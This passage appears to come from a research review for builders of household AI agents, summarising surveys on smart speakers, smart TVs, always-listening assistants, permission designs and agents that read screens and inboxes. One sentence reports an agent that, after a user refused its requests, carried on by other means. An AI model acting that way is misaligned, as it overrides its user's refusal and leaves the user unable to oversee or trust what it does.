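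| Weather updates, to an organization | Email content, to an organization | exp(1.040) | 2.8 |

These ratios compare odds, so they are easy to misread as numbers of people. Excluding neutral answers, about 71 percent of ratings accepted a partner as recipient and 12 percent accepted visitors, so partners were accepted about six times as often. The odds calculated from those percentages differ by a factor of about 18. The regression's figure of 26 is higher because it compares partners and visitors for the same information type and similar respondents.

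The recipient mattered more than any other detail, whether it was a person or an organization. The comparison between the two kinds of skill is the most useful for builders, because both recipients are outside companies. People were much more willing to accept an outside company that needed the information to do what they asked, so they evidently don't object to all outside companies. However, the survey can't fully separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the purpose, because most scenarios gave each organization its own purpose, such as sending a driver or investigating a crime. That may be why law enforcement was at least as acceptable as the assistant's provider.

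Users were surprisingly reluctant to have their email shared. Before the main survey, 23 people rated home camera footage (4.4 out of 5) and diagnosis results (4.1) as more sensitive than email content (4.0). Yet when the recipient was another person, the odds that users would accept the sharing were about seven times as high for footage as for email, and nearly six times as high for diagnoses. A likely reason is that a partner or parent may need to check the front door or know about an illness, while hardly anyone else needs to read the user's email.

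On average, respondents accepted email going to a skill that reads it aloud, but not to a music skill. This is encouraging for an inbox agent that serves only the mailbox's owner. But 86 percent of ratings rejected email going to other people, so users probably wouldn't want an agent to answer a housemate's questions from their mailbox.

Assistant users and non-users again gave similar answers. After adjustment for privacy attitudes and other traits, non-users had slightly higher odds of accepting a flow, by a factor of 1.2 for people and 1.1 for organizations. In 2018, owners of smart home devices were slightly more accepting than non-owners. Neither difference is large enough to justify separate defaults.

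### Why a stated purpose scored worse

The conditions produced the survey's strangest result. This table compares each version of the questions about organizations with the version that stated a purpose and offered no condition:

| Version | Odds of acceptance, relative to a purpose with no condition |
|---|---|
| Purpose, and the user can review or delete the data | 10.3 |
| Purpose, and the data is anonymous | 9.9 |
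| Purpose, and the data is kept confidential | 8.9 |
| Purpose, and the user is notified | 8.2 |
| Purpose, and storage only as long as necessary | 6.0 |
| No purpose and no condition | 3.1 |

The first ratio is exp(2.337). The last ratio is odd because it implies that an organization triples its odds of acceptance by not saying why it wants the data. When the recipient was a person, stating a purpose raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5, as one would expect.

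The most likely explanation is the question format. "No condition" appeared in a grid beside five safeguards, where it must have looked like a refusal to offer any of them. The question without a purpose listed the five organizations but no safeguards, so it didn't remind respondents that safeguards were missing. Neither version of the questions about people mentioned safeguards, and stating the purpose helped there. Apthorpe and colleagues had guarded against this problem by first asking for ratings without conditions.

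Some of the purposes may also have put people off. Respondents told only that a company gets the data can imagine a harmless reason, and the real one may be worse. The survey can't separate this effect from that of the grid because both changed at once. Showing "no condition" on its own to half of the respondents would separate the two effects.

The published table may also contain a mistake. Abdi and colleagues searched their data for simple rules that held in about two-thirds of ratings or more, whatever the other details were. They found that flows with no purpose and no condition were unacceptable in 78 percent of ratings. They list no rule for flows with a purpose but no condition, even though the regression implies that about 92 percent of those ratings were negative. Swapped labels in the table would explain the missing rule.

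But the other published figures don't fit swapped labels. With the labels as printed, the regression implies an average rejection rate of about 64 percent across the seven versions, close to the overall rate of 65 percent implied by the statistics published with the rules. With the labels swapped, the average would be about 40 percent. The result is probably real, and the rule may have disappeared when the researchers merged overlapping rules.

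These results suggest that the tenfold advantage of review and deletion is probably inflated. It falls to about 3.3-fold when the comparison is with the version that had neither a purpose nor a condition. People still rejected most of the flows that were vague about purpose, so the results don't support being vague. The five safeguards also scored close together, so the survey is clearer evidence that people want some protection than of which one they want. Anonymity came a close second here, although it rarely made a detectable difference in 2018.

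### What speaker owners want done with their recordings

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners about recordings that Amazon or Google had stored from their speakers. During the survey, a browser extension played five randomly chosen recordings from each owner's history, without giving the researchers access to them. Owners could therefore judge specific recordings, such as a request for a song or a timer, rather than audio in general.

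Many users didn't know that the recordings existed. Only 48 percent correctly said the company kept them indefinitely, while 41 percent thought it saved them temporarily and 4 percent thought it didn't save them at all. Fifty-six percent had never heard of the web page where they could review their recordings. Of those who had, almost half didn't know they could delete anything there. The right to review or delete data did best in the survey by Abdi and colleagues, but it is of little use to people who don't know they have it.

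Owners mostly found their own recordings dull, and one said that anyone in the household who listened to them would be "bored to death". They would have deleted only about a quarter of what they heard. They accepted storing 91 percent of the recordings for a week and 58 percent for a year, but rejected permanent storage for 47 percent.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents wanted the company to delete recordings after a fixed period, with a median of 28 days, and 78 percent said they would probably turn on automatic deletion. Listing the periods side by side may again have made the longest one look worse. Shortly after the survey, Google introduced optional deletion after 3 or 18 months. But 49 percent of respondents had chosen a period shorter than three months, and people who have never found the settings page won't turn the option on.

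Acceptance also depended on what the company did with a recording. Owners accepted its use for improving the assistant for 74 percent of recordings, and for new features from the same company for 66 percent. They rejected its use for the company's own promotional offers for 49 percent of recordings, for useful features from other companies for 50 percent, and for other companies' promotional offers for 65 percent. The resistance to other companies' features seems compatible with the later finding that people accept relevant skills, because a relevant skill carries out a request the user has just made, while "additional functionality powered by other companies" could be anything.

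Keeping only a transcript may not reassure people. When Malkin and colleagues asked about the same uses of a transcript without the audio, the answers were largely the same. People evidently cared about how their words were used, even with the voice removed.

Smart speaker owners cared who listened to their recordings. They found a quality check by an employee unacceptable for 31 percent of recordings, but a check by a computer program unacceptable for only 15 percent. Egelman, one of the survey's researchers, had presented a similar result at a US Federal Trade Commission workshop in 2016, from an earlier study in which people were significantly less concerned about sharing data with recipients that weren't human. The survey result may not carry over to an agent that can repeat what it hears, because the program in the survey only checked quality.

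Owners were more protective of other people than of themselves. One was "kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording". Of the owners who wanted to delete something, 13.5 percent gave children's voices as the reason and 8 percent gave guests' voices, although the words were often harmless. Owners said more than 10 percent of the recordings were accidental, containing noise, the TV or someone who wasn't talking to the device.

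The figures probably understate people's concerns, because everyone in the survey had already bought a speaker, controlled its account and agreed to install the researchers' extension. The recordings were mostly intentional commands, and a device that needs no wake word would hold very different material.

### How much distance adds

Neither survey says much about the route the data takes. Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 survey in China found higher perceived risk once data left the home or the provider, measured this in steps, on a scale from 1 to 7:

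| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| It stays on the device | 4.59 |
| To other devices in the home | 4.55 |
| Over the internet | 4.89 |
| To the provider | 4.66 |
| To other companies | 4.85 |

The pattern is consistent, but the differences are small. On a seven-point scale, the score rises by about a third of a point when data leaves the home, and by about another fifth of a point when it goes from the provider to other companies. Even data that never leaves the device scores above the midpoint of 4. Processing data locally may therefore help, but it won't make a device seem safe to people who are uneasy about having it at all.

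The type of information made at least as much difference. Communication data had an average risk rating of 4.89, compared with 4.30 for data about daily tasks. The purpose also mattered. The same location data was rated less risky when used for food recommendations (4.65) than for viewing a map (4.90). In 40 follow-up interviews, one person called sharing a location with a ride service an "agreed-upon exchange for that specific service". Another compared an assistant that passes data to other companies to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house".

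Encryption reduced perceived risk more than anonymization did. When the description said that the data was encrypted, participants rated sending it over the internet as about as safe as keeping it in the home. Interviewees pointed out that encryption protects data only in transit and doesn't limit what the recipient does with it. These ratings measure perceived risk, though, and people can accept a data flow they consider risky because they want the service.

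### What people believe a smart TV does

People buy a speaker because it listens. Many people buy a smart TV because it is the TV in the shop, and they may not want or even know about its sensors. In November 2016, Malkin, Bernd and colleagues, in *What Can't Data Be Used For?* (2018), surveyed 591 Americans, of whom 61 percent owned a smart TV and another 27 percent were considering buying one. Each respondent read about one of six features:

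| Feature | Data involved |
|---|---|
| Voice commands | Audio |
| Personalized recommendations | Viewing history |
| Gesture control | Video |
| Recognizing who is watching | Photos |
| Detecting who enters or leaves the room | Photos |
| Apps from other companies | Not specified |

The researchers asked what the TV does when nobody is using the feature. The answers varied so much that the researchers gave up categorizing them. Some people thought that the TV recorded constantly, since otherwise it couldn't notice a gesture. Others thought it responded only to particular commands, and one based this on an Xbox Kinect, a motion sensor for video games. Most people, however, assumed that the TV kept track of everything they watched.

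People also disagreed about where the analysis happens. For voice, gestures and presence, roughly half believed that the TV analyzed the data itself. For recommendations and recognizing viewers, about half believed that it sent the data elsewhere. Owners were no more confident than other people, and their beliefs did not differ detectably, so owning a smart TV evidently doesn't teach people how it works.

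When asked whether a human would have access to the data, 39 percent of respondents said yes, 29 percent said no and 32 percent were unsure. These figures describe expectations, so an agent's provider can't take the 39 percent as permission to let staff look at screenshots.

Users can overestimate as well as underestimate what their devices collect and keep. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier lab study in which 58 percent of users thought their device stored data forever, when it discarded the data after some time. About 30 percent wrongly thought the devices collected no personal information such as names and birth dates. Users may not give a builder credit for deleting data promptly unless they can see that the product does so.

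### Repurposing, and the laws people imagine

The TV respondents were much surer about what they wanted. They objected to nearly every recipient the researchers named, from law enforcement to advertisers. The TV's manufacturer was the most acceptable recipient overall, yet 77 percent found its access unacceptable. A majority accepted only TV networks and cable companies, and only for viewing history. These companies have an obvious interest in what people watch, so the exception resembles the higher scores for relevant skills on speakers.

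Many of the same people expected the uses they rejected. The study's title comes from a respondent who asked, "what can't data be used for?" A slight majority thought the company would use audio or video for other purposes, and a larger majority thought so about viewing history, but only 28 percent thought so about photos. Sixty-one percent thought the company was likely to combine TV data with data from their phones and computers to build a profile of them.

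The TV survey is good evidence that expectations alone don't define privacy norms, so repurposing doesn't become acceptable just because everybody expects it. For viewing history, people both expected and tolerated more sharing, so the two can go together, but tolerance was still well below expectation. A survey about an agent should include separate questions on what people think will happen and whether it should.

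Some respondents relied on protections that didn't exist. Asked whether any law prevented TV makers from sharing data from the home, 18 percent referred to privacy laws that they assumed would stop or limit it, and others cited the US Constitution. Nine percent thought the company's own privacy policy would restrict it, although companies usually write these policies to permit a great deal. Of the 486 people who gave classifiable answers, 35 percent believed that some kind of strong legal protection existed.

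Of the people who believed in strong protection, 44 percent thought that the company would not use their data for other purposes, compared with 31 percent of the rest. People who had read about photos were the most likely to believe in protection, and they also objected most strongly to sharing. Malkin and colleagues suggest that people are most likely to assume a law exists where they object most, though they say this needs more research. If so, some people who seem relaxed about a device's camera may wrongly believe that a law protects them.

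The survey is limited because some of the features were rare in 2016 and people without a smart TV had to imagine owning one. The answers about photos in particular are first reactions to an unfamiliar idea.

### Accepting a TV that is hard to refuse

Most respondents said they would probably turn a feature off if the company shared their data, from 63 percent for viewing history to 85 percent for recognizing viewers. They could do this only if they knew about the feature.

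Many TVs now use automatic content recognition, which identifies what is on the screen from its sound or picture, much as the app Shazam identifies a song. It can identify cable programs and DVDs as well as streaming. *Watching TV with the Second-Party* (2024) reports that all major manufacturers use it, and US regulators sued one of them, Vizio, in 2017 for using it without consent. Turning it off works on some recent models. In *Testing Smart TV Tracking*, the review site RTINGS found that doing so stopped or sharply changed the network traffic associated with it on Samsung, Sony and LG sets.

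In Consumer Reports' *We Asked TV Owners to Find Their Privacy Settings. Here's What Happened*, 16 volunteers looked for privacy settings in screenshots of their own type of TV. None had read the whole user agreement when setting up their TV, and none had realized they could control any of the data collection. Samsung's agreement ran to more than 8,000 words. Samsung and LG owners who refused the agreements lost streaming, and an Android TV would not work at all until its owner accepted. One participant asked, "So what's the point of fighting it?"

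More recent interviews suggest that this attitude has lasted. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 smart TV users for *Understanding User Privacy Concerns of Shared Smart TVs*. The users were unsure what their TVs collected and wanted clearer information. They were uncomfortable with how companies handled their data but felt forced to accept it because they couldn't opt out. Both samples are small, but their results are consistent with each other and with the 2016 survey. Continued use of a TV is therefore poor evidence that its owner finds the data practices acceptable.

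Wang and colleagues also asked about sharing a TV with other people. Sharing one with acquaintances in a private home caused significantly less concern than using one in a hotel or an Airbnb. A hotel guest doesn't control the device and can't know who will use it next. An agent on a shared screen, such as one in a meeting room, might cause similar unease even among people who like having one on their own laptop.

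People can see where their data goes and still want to keep using a device. Khatun and colleagues gave 35 people a report of the real network traffic from devices in their homes, and gave 132 others a simulated report with more or less advertising traffic. In both groups, people whose trust in the device was confirmed were more satisfied and more inclined to keep using it. Willingness to block some of the traffic was related to satisfaction with the device among people who saw their own traffic, but among those who saw simulated reports it depended mainly on how much they worried about data collection in general. The studies recorded what people said they would block, which may be more than they would block if doing so stopped the device from working properly.

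### Where the two devices agree and where they differ

With both smart speakers and smart TVs, people are most tolerant of data collection when the data serves the function they are using. They are least tolerant when a company uses the data for advertising or shares it with someone who has no part in the task. Even after living with the device, they know little about how their data is stored or who can access it. These findings come from different researchers, question formats and years, so a builder can rely on them more than on any single percentage.

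Speaker owners and TV respondents differed most on whether the company that makes the device could use their data. Speaker owners accepted the provider's use of 74 percent of their recordings to improve the assistant, while 77 percent of the TV respondents rejected the manufacturer's access. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were asked. The speaker owners had just heard their own request for a song, and the question included a reason for using the recording. The TV respondents were thinking about data in the abstract, and the question about the manufacturer included no new reason for its access.

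But part of the gap is probably real. Most speaker recordings begin when somebody talks to the device, while a TV that takes photos to detect who is in the room captures people who haven't asked it to do anything. The TV survey supports this explanation, because its respondents objected less to sharing viewing history, which a TV almost inevitably has, than to sharing photos. People also have more ways to limit a speaker. They can mute or unplug it during a private conversation and still have a working TV, whereas some TVs require users' agreement before showing a picture.

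A household agent can hear both commands addressed to it and conversations that are not. When the user asks it to add milk to the shopping list, the speaker findings are a fair guide to what users will accept the provider doing with the recording. When it overhears the sister's diagnosis from across the kitchen, the photos taken by a TV are a closer comparison, and the 74 percent acceptance of using a spoken command is very weak evidence that users would let the provider keep what the agent heard.

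## Continuous listening and watching, and how people want to be asked

A wake word starts the recording and shows that somebody wants the device to listen. *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (Tabassum, Kosiński and colleagues, 2019) notes that saying the wake word often implies consent to the request that follows.

An agent that listens or watches continuously has no such signal. To notice that somebody in the kitchen has mentioned running out of milk, it has to process everything anyone says there. It has to interpret a remark about the sister's diagnosis before it can tell that the remark has nothing to do with shopping. The agent therefore can't get permission before it perceives something, but it can still get permission before keeping that information, passing it to another company or acting on it.

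Malkin, Egelman and Wagner (2019), in *Privacy Controls for Always-Listening Devices*, describe the move to always-listening devices as a change of default: instead of opting in to each interaction, users would have to block the ones that should stay private. In the steps they describe, a device might first accept its name anywhere in a sentence, then obey a command such as "louder" without its name, and finally respond to speech not addressed to it. At each step the software has less evidence that the words were meant for it.

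Ordinary permissions don't help much with continuous listening. A phone's microphone permission applies to everything the microphone picks up, and most other controls also depend on facts about the data, such as its source or recipient. Two conversations between the same two people can match on all of those facts even though one is about dinner and the other is about an illness. A useful control has to examine the content, so the software that protects the conversation must listen to it too. Malkin and his co-authors therefore trust the provider with all the audio and restrict only apps from other companies. Two later experiments also assume that the provider can be trusted, although it is one of the recipients that people worry about.

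A recording light also stops being informative if it is always on. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that the device could instead signal when it detects a new voice, a child or a chance to help, though they admit that people may overlook the signal.

### What people would share, and for what

In January 2019, Tabassum and colleagues played each of 178 American adults about two minutes of real conversation from linguists' recordings. The topics included health, relationships, shopping and travel. Participants imagined that they were one of the speakers and that an always-listening assistant had heard them. Each proposed at least three services the assistant could offer and, for each service, said whether it could use all, part or none of the conversation.

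Of the 517 services in the analysis, 41 percent recommended products, places or other services. Another 25 percent provided general information, such as the symptoms of an illness, and 15 percent tracked things such as appointments or a child's weight. Only about 3 percent involved buying something. Existing assistants could already do most of this on request, so continuous listening mainly removed the need to ask.

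Participants refused to share the conversation for 47 percent of the services, even though they had thought of the services themselves and rated more than three-quarters of them as useful. They allowed part of the conversation to be shared for 25 percent and all of it for 28 percent. About 39 percent of participants agreed to every service they had proposed, 30 percent refused every one, and the rest varied their answers. Recommendations were the most popular idea but also caused the most discomfort, perhaps because they resemble advertising.

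The researchers used a regression to find out what predicted consent. These are the effects on the odds of a more permissive answer:

| Predictor | Calculation | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| One point more comfortable with the service | exp(0.68) | 2.0 times |
| One point more useful | exp(0.61) | 1.8 times |
| Owns a smart speaker | exp(0.76) | 2.1 times |
| Conversation one point more sensitive | exp(-0.23) | 0.8 times |

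Comfort with sharing a conversation is nearly the same as willingness to share it, so a builder learns little from the first row. The conversation's topic had no detectable effect after the model accounted for comfort and sensitivity, but this is misleading because both depend on the topic. Participants rated talk about travel, shopping and food as less sensitive than talk about health. They were less comfortable sharing conversations about relationships than those about health.

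The gap between owners and non-owners is larger than in the smart home surveys, where it was small and didn't always go in the same direction. Owners may have grown used to being heard, or people who dislike listening devices may not buy them.

Nearly three-quarters of participants mentioned privacy when they explained their answers. Fifteen disliked the idea of an assistant making decisions for them, and eight of them would have accepted the service if it asked first. Only five people mentioned interruptions, but none of the participants had had to answer such an assistant's questions.

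### Forty-six people and a simulated assistant

A runtime permission is a request an agent makes when it is about to use something it has perceived. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) tested this with 23 pairs of people who already knew each other, mostly couples and relatives. Each pair talked over a video call about cooking dinner, their weekend and a vacation. A researcher posing as the assistant listened, searched the web and pasted the results onto a shared screen as suggestions 5 to 25 seconds later.

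If somebody asked whether it was warm in Hawaii, a bell rang and the screen showed a request to let the weather app share "Hawaii". In the researchers' intended design, the app had already heard the whole conversation, but it ran in a sealed-off environment, and the permission controlled which words could leave.

For the first five minutes, the assistant asked every time. Participants then tried two other versions for ten minutes each, in random order. One let them set rules, such as always allowing the weather app to use locations. The other asked once or twice for each app and then supposedly predicted their answers.

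Participants approved most requests. The researchers gave no percentage because they considered the sample too small for statistics. When they refused a request, participants usually did so because they didn't need the service, such as directions to a place they knew well.

Each session also included a request from an app unrelated to the conversation, such as one for bedtime stories. Participants allowed fewer than a quarter of these requests, mostly through inattention or habit. This is encouraging, but people were probably more alert during a short study than they would be after a month at home. Most also thought the requests were mistakes like those Siri makes, so they might not have suspected an app that was really trying to collect data.

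Everyone found it annoying to be asked every time, including the people who wanted more control. A slight majority preferred prediction to rules. Many liked a fourth option, auditing, even better, though the researchers only described it to them. With auditing, the assistant approves every request automatically and keeps a list that the user can check later.

People preferred fewer interruptions largely because they saw little harm in an assistant that only looked things up. "I don't see any damage that it can do," one said. They worried much more about what it might do without asking, such as buying something, messaging a friend or canceling a dinner before the people talking had made a decision. Many also saw the permission requests as a way to manage suggestions rather than to protect privacy. They never thought of the apps as separate from the assistant, so being asked which app could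 receive the word "Hawaii" meant little to them.

Finer control also took effort. The rules version offered four choices and confused nearly half of the participants. Some couldn't tell whether "always allow" applied to the app or to the words they had just said. One assumed the permission would expire at the end of the day.

The study probably overstates the appeal of prediction, because a person was running the assistant and the predictions never had to work. People who wanted fewer interruptions also did not necessarily trust the system. When the researchers asked about reading a credit card number aloud near the device, only one person thought the permissions would be enough protection. Others said they would leave the room or unplug the device.

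The paper is inconsistent about continuous listening. It reports in its results that always-listening didn't bother people on the whole, but says in its recommendations that most participants were uncomfortable with it. Perhaps people liked the idea of the device but wanted to choose when it listened. Malkin and colleagues recommend a default that would suit such people, in which the user turns on continuous listening for one conversation or a short period. During that time, the assistant approves routine requests automatically but still asks before doing anything with consequences.

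### Choosing apps for an assistant that always listens

What people say about permissions may differ from what they do, so Liu and Malkin (2022), in *Effects of Privacy Permissions on User Choices in Voice Assistant App Stores*, built a working mock app store. It offered 18 apps, including a calendar, a recipe search and a baby monitor, for an imaginary always-listening assistant. The 214 participants installed the apps they thought they would use if given the device.

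There were three versions of the assistant. In one, every app heard everything. In another, an app heard only speech on its own topic, such as travel for a flight-booking app. In the third, the assistant processed speech locally and sent an app's developer only what the app needed, such as a destination and a price. Each participant visited the store twice, with a different version each time. The table shows the average number of apps they installed:

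| | No protection | Limited by topic | Limited in what it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visit | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Second visit | 3.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Second visit, people who had opened any app's permissions | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 |
| Second visit, people who had not | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

On the first visit, the protections made no detectable difference to how many apps participants installed, even though participants had just read about them and answered a comprehension question. On the second visit, participants installed significantly fewer apps without protections. Liu and Malkin conclude that people install more apps when the protections are stronger, at least once something draws their attention to privacy.

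On the second visit, people with either protection installed fewer apps on average (4.7 and 5.2) than people with no protection on a first visit (5.5). Everyone without protection on the second visit had just used a version that had some, so they may have been reacting to the loss. A real buyer with one device would never experience that loss. Builders shouldn't expect stronger permissions alone to increase installations, though removing a protection that users know about could reduce them.

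Only 29 percent of participants ever opened an app's permissions, the page that described the protection. The differences were largest in this group, but these people probably cared more about privacy to begin with, so making everyone open the permissions might not have the same effect. Many of the others also wanted the protection. About 70 percent of the people who compared either protection with none preferred the protection, and 57 percent of all participants gave better privacy as the reason for their preference.

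### What each way of asking costs

Asking for permission at installation takes the least attention because users answer once and can skip the reading, but it fails for the same reason. Malkin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 17 percent of smartphone users paid attention to permissions, and the app store did only somewhat better. Even careful readers have to decide before they know what people will say in front of the device.

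Asking at each use gives the user something concrete to judge, but the requests become a burden as they add up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with AI agents and finds that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, because approving each action could mean answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. The analysis covers only reports of problems, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

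*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that the most common approval prompts are also among the least informative, often showing only a one-line command. Some agents ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This might suit a request to book a trip, but an assistant that is only listening has no plan for them to approve.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several requests, watched the agent carry on by other means, and could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The study quotes no simple remedy for this problem.

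Asking by category replaces many small decisions with a few large ones. Malkin and colleagues proposed several ways to do this in 2019, most of which limit an app to the speech it needs:

| Proposal | What the app gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Sentences containing words such as "remind" or "forget" | People can say the same thing in many ways, and words have several meanings |
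| Topics | Speech about a subject such as travel | Conversations mix subjects, and some apps need more than one |
| Similarity of meaning | Speech that a language model places near the app's purpose | Users can't easily see what this covers |
| Derived features | The language, speaker or mood, without the words | Somebody has to decide which features to offer |
| Local processing | All speech, but it can send out only certain details, such as dates | Open text, such as the title of a calendar event, can carry anything |
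| Examples | Speech like the samples that the user saw before installing | The samples go out of date when the developer changes the app |

Paid reviewers could check examples against the developer's description so that users don't have to. The assistant could then ask the user only when it was still unsure.

Permissions granted by category fail when the category is too broad or the permission lasts too long. A flight-booking app might pick up somebody ordering a flight of beers. Someone who lets a calendar app use dates may have forgotten by the time one of those dates is for a clinic appointment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which also found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation.

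Asking by exception means allowing everything except what the user has blocked, or asking only about unusual requests. It takes little attention and suits people who consider most of their talk harmless. But the software has to recognize the exceptions, and it can find a credit card number much more easily than gossip. A dishonest app could also listen for "past word" to get around a block on "password". Users may also leave things off their list of what to block. The pairs in the 2022 study readily mentioned bank details, but only two people brought up medical information, so a list based on their first thoughts might not have protected the sister's diagnosis.

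An assistant could try to learn the exceptions from past answers, but those answers are hard to interpret. In the 2022 study, people often refused a request because the suggestion wasn't useful, not because they minded sharing the information. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than from trust.

Reviewing afterwards takes no effort until the user decides to look, which is probably why so many participants liked it. But only a minority opened the review screen during the 2022 study, mostly out of curiosity, and many smart speaker owners had never heard of the page that listed their recordings. Review also comes too late to prevent a disclosure, though it is still worth having as a backup because it can reveal faults that no prompt would catch.

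In October 2026, a user of Meta's smart glasses found recordings and transcripts of ordinary conversations in the glasses' app, although the setting for responding without the wake phrase was off, according to TechSpot's *Meta's smart glasses were recording conversations without the wake phrase, company admits* (2026). Other owners reported the same problem. Meta said it had resolved the issue but didn't explain the cause, and pointed out that people can review and delete their voice logs. The log revealed the problem only because a user read it, after the glasses had already recorded the conversations.

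A household agent needs more than one method. The best-supported combination is to let the user start and stop continuous listening, ask before actions with consequences, and keep a readable log. The user should not have to approve each lookup. Blocking financial and medical details is a sensible addition, as long as nobody relies on it to catch everything.

### Always-on agents in daily use

The early studies had to simulate or imagine an always-on assistant. In *VisionClaw*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) built one by connecting Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to Google's Gemini model and to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can send email, browse the web and manage a calendar. The glasses streamed sound and about one picture per second. A wearer could look at a book and ask the agent to check its reviews and add it to a shopping cart. In a lab test with 12 people, the system was 13 to 37 percent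 faster than glasses that couldn't act or a phone agent that couldn't see.

Four of the researchers then wore the glasses in their daily lives and made 555 spoken requests, only 39 percent of which used the camera. An email briefing or a calendar check doesn't require a view of the room, and Liu and colleagues conclude that always-on agents may not always need video. The system's audio-only mode was meant to save battery and cope with poor connections. Since most requests didn't use the camera, this mode would probably also be a reasonable default for privacy, with the camera turning on when a request needs it.

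The "always-on" system was also used for only a small part of each day. The four wearers used it for 25.8 hours over 55 person-days, or about 28 minutes a day, and a typical session lasted 16 minutes. This is close to the listening sessions that Malkin and colleagues had recommended.

Some uses did depend on earlier recording. One wearer decided during a casual conversation that it was worth keeping and said "save this conversation to memory". Another asked about a printed paper that was no longer in view, and the agent used what it had already seen. A system that waited for permission before capturing anything would have failed both times. A short recording that the device constantly overwrites might have been enough, but it would still have captured the other person's words before anybody asked to save them.

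The deployment is weak evidence of what users will accept, because the wearers had built the system. They chose to test it on themselves partly because of the privacy risks. They report worrying less about their privacy than expected because the data stayed under the user's control, but Google also received the pictures and sound through its model. Their experience is better evidence of what users will let an agent do. Like the pairs in 2022, they were comfortable handing over small tasks but wanted to check important emails and purchases themselves.

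Some products need continuous video. Willison (2026) quotes the argument that augmented-reality glasses must record everything the wearer sees to place information over it, and that a chip small enough for the frame can't do the processing. That may be true, but an agent that answers aloud doesn't have to record video continuously. The Straits Times' *Meta launches AI gadget Charm as race for post-smartphone hardware heats up* (2026) reports that Meta introduced glasses without a camera in September 2026 in response to privacy concerns. Removing the camera doesn't stop the microphone from recording, however, and the faulty recordings a few weeks later were of speech.

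Another approach is to make the device show when it is listening. *The Pen* (2026) describes an assistant that people wear on the ear for one short task and take off when the task ends. The wearer doesn't have to remember to turn continuous listening off, which five people in the 2022 study said they would forget to do. A kitchen speaker isn't worn, so its listening sessions should end on a timer.

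## Agents that read screens and inboxes

A microphone picks up only what people say while it is on. An agent that reads a screen or an inbox also gets what people wrote last week or ten years ago, so limiting how long it runs protects people's privacy much less.

### How an agent takes in a screen

One way for an agent to read a screen is to take a screenshot, which an AI model then interprets. If the agent also operates the computer, it picks an action, such as clicking at a certain point, carries it out and takes another screenshot to see what happened. Booking a train this way can take dozens of screenshots, and each one includes whatever else is visible at the time.

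The other way for an agent to read a screen is through the accessibility tree, a structured text version of the interface. Operating systems and browsers provide it for screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind people. It lists the elements of a window with their roles, labels and contents, such as a button labeled "Send" or a text box labeled "To" that contains "Dr. Patel". A model can often process this text with less computation than a picture, and the tree identifies exactly what the agent can press.

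Neither method is always more private. A screenshot captures photos and any notification on screen at the time, while a tree usually leaves out pictures but can include text that the user has scrolled out of view. But software can remove a field labeled "Balance" from a tree more easily than it can find and cover the same figure in a screenshot. Google's assistant Gemini has separate switches for screen text and screenshots, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026). Turning off only screenshots may do little to hide a bank balance, because the balance is text.

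Agents also differ in when they read the screen. Gemini can read it automatically, or only when the user chooses "Ask about…". Choosing "Ask about…" works somewhat like saying a wake word, while automatic reading is a form of continuous perception.

### How an agent takes in an inbox

An email agent normally connects to the user's mail account. The user signs in to the mail service and approves a request. The service then issues a token that lets the agent fetch messages without the user's password. The agent can search the mailbox, open messages and pass their text to a model, even while the user's laptop is shut.

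A user who connects a mailbox to an agent usually approves types of action, such as reading or sending, rather than access to particular messages. Connecting it to find one receipt may therefore give the agent access to everything in the account. An agent that operates the computer can also open the mail app and read the inbox on the screen.

### Work, health, money and friends in one view

People in a room keep the parts of their lives separate by noticing who is there. A sister can wait until a neighbor has left before she mentions her diagnosis. People may use the same kitchen for a work call and a family lunch, but rarely at the same time.

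A laptop can show a work spreadsheet, a friend's message and a clinic reminder at once. An inbox lists payslips, test results, bank letters and news of a divorce together by date. The user receives these as an employee, a patient, a customer or a friend, and each relationship has its own norms. A single permission to "see my screen" or "read my mail" covers all of this material.

Tran and colleagues asked respondents about 14 kinds of personal information. The ones respondents most often called sensitive were their Social Security number, location over time, health, and the content of their texts and phone calls. Most of these could appear on a person's screen in an afternoon.

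### What people say about giving a chatbot access

The survey by Tran and colleagues also contains some of the most direct evidence on acceptance. Apart from the vignettes, the researchers asked respondents whether they would give a chatbot access to four kinds of data in return for more personalized answers, and whether they would do so for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), with 50 as neutral.

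| Data the chatbot could access | In return for personalized answers | In return for the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Email scored lowest both with and without the subscription offer. The offer raised email's score by about 8 points, the largest increase for any kind of data, but the score stayed far below neutral. Answers about email also became more spread out (the standard deviation rose from 23.8 to 32.1), which suggests that the offer persuaded some people but left many others unmoved.

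The same respondents considered chatbot conversations more sensitive than email, yet they were much more willing to let a chatbot use the conversations, so sensitivity can't explain this order. A likely reason is that the chatbot's provider already has the conversations, while the emails would reach a new recipient. Other answers support this. Respondents were roughly neutral about using their chat history to improve search results (47.7) or product recommendations (46.9), and they opposed using it for content moderation on their social media (32.6) or to make their posts more popular (26.6).

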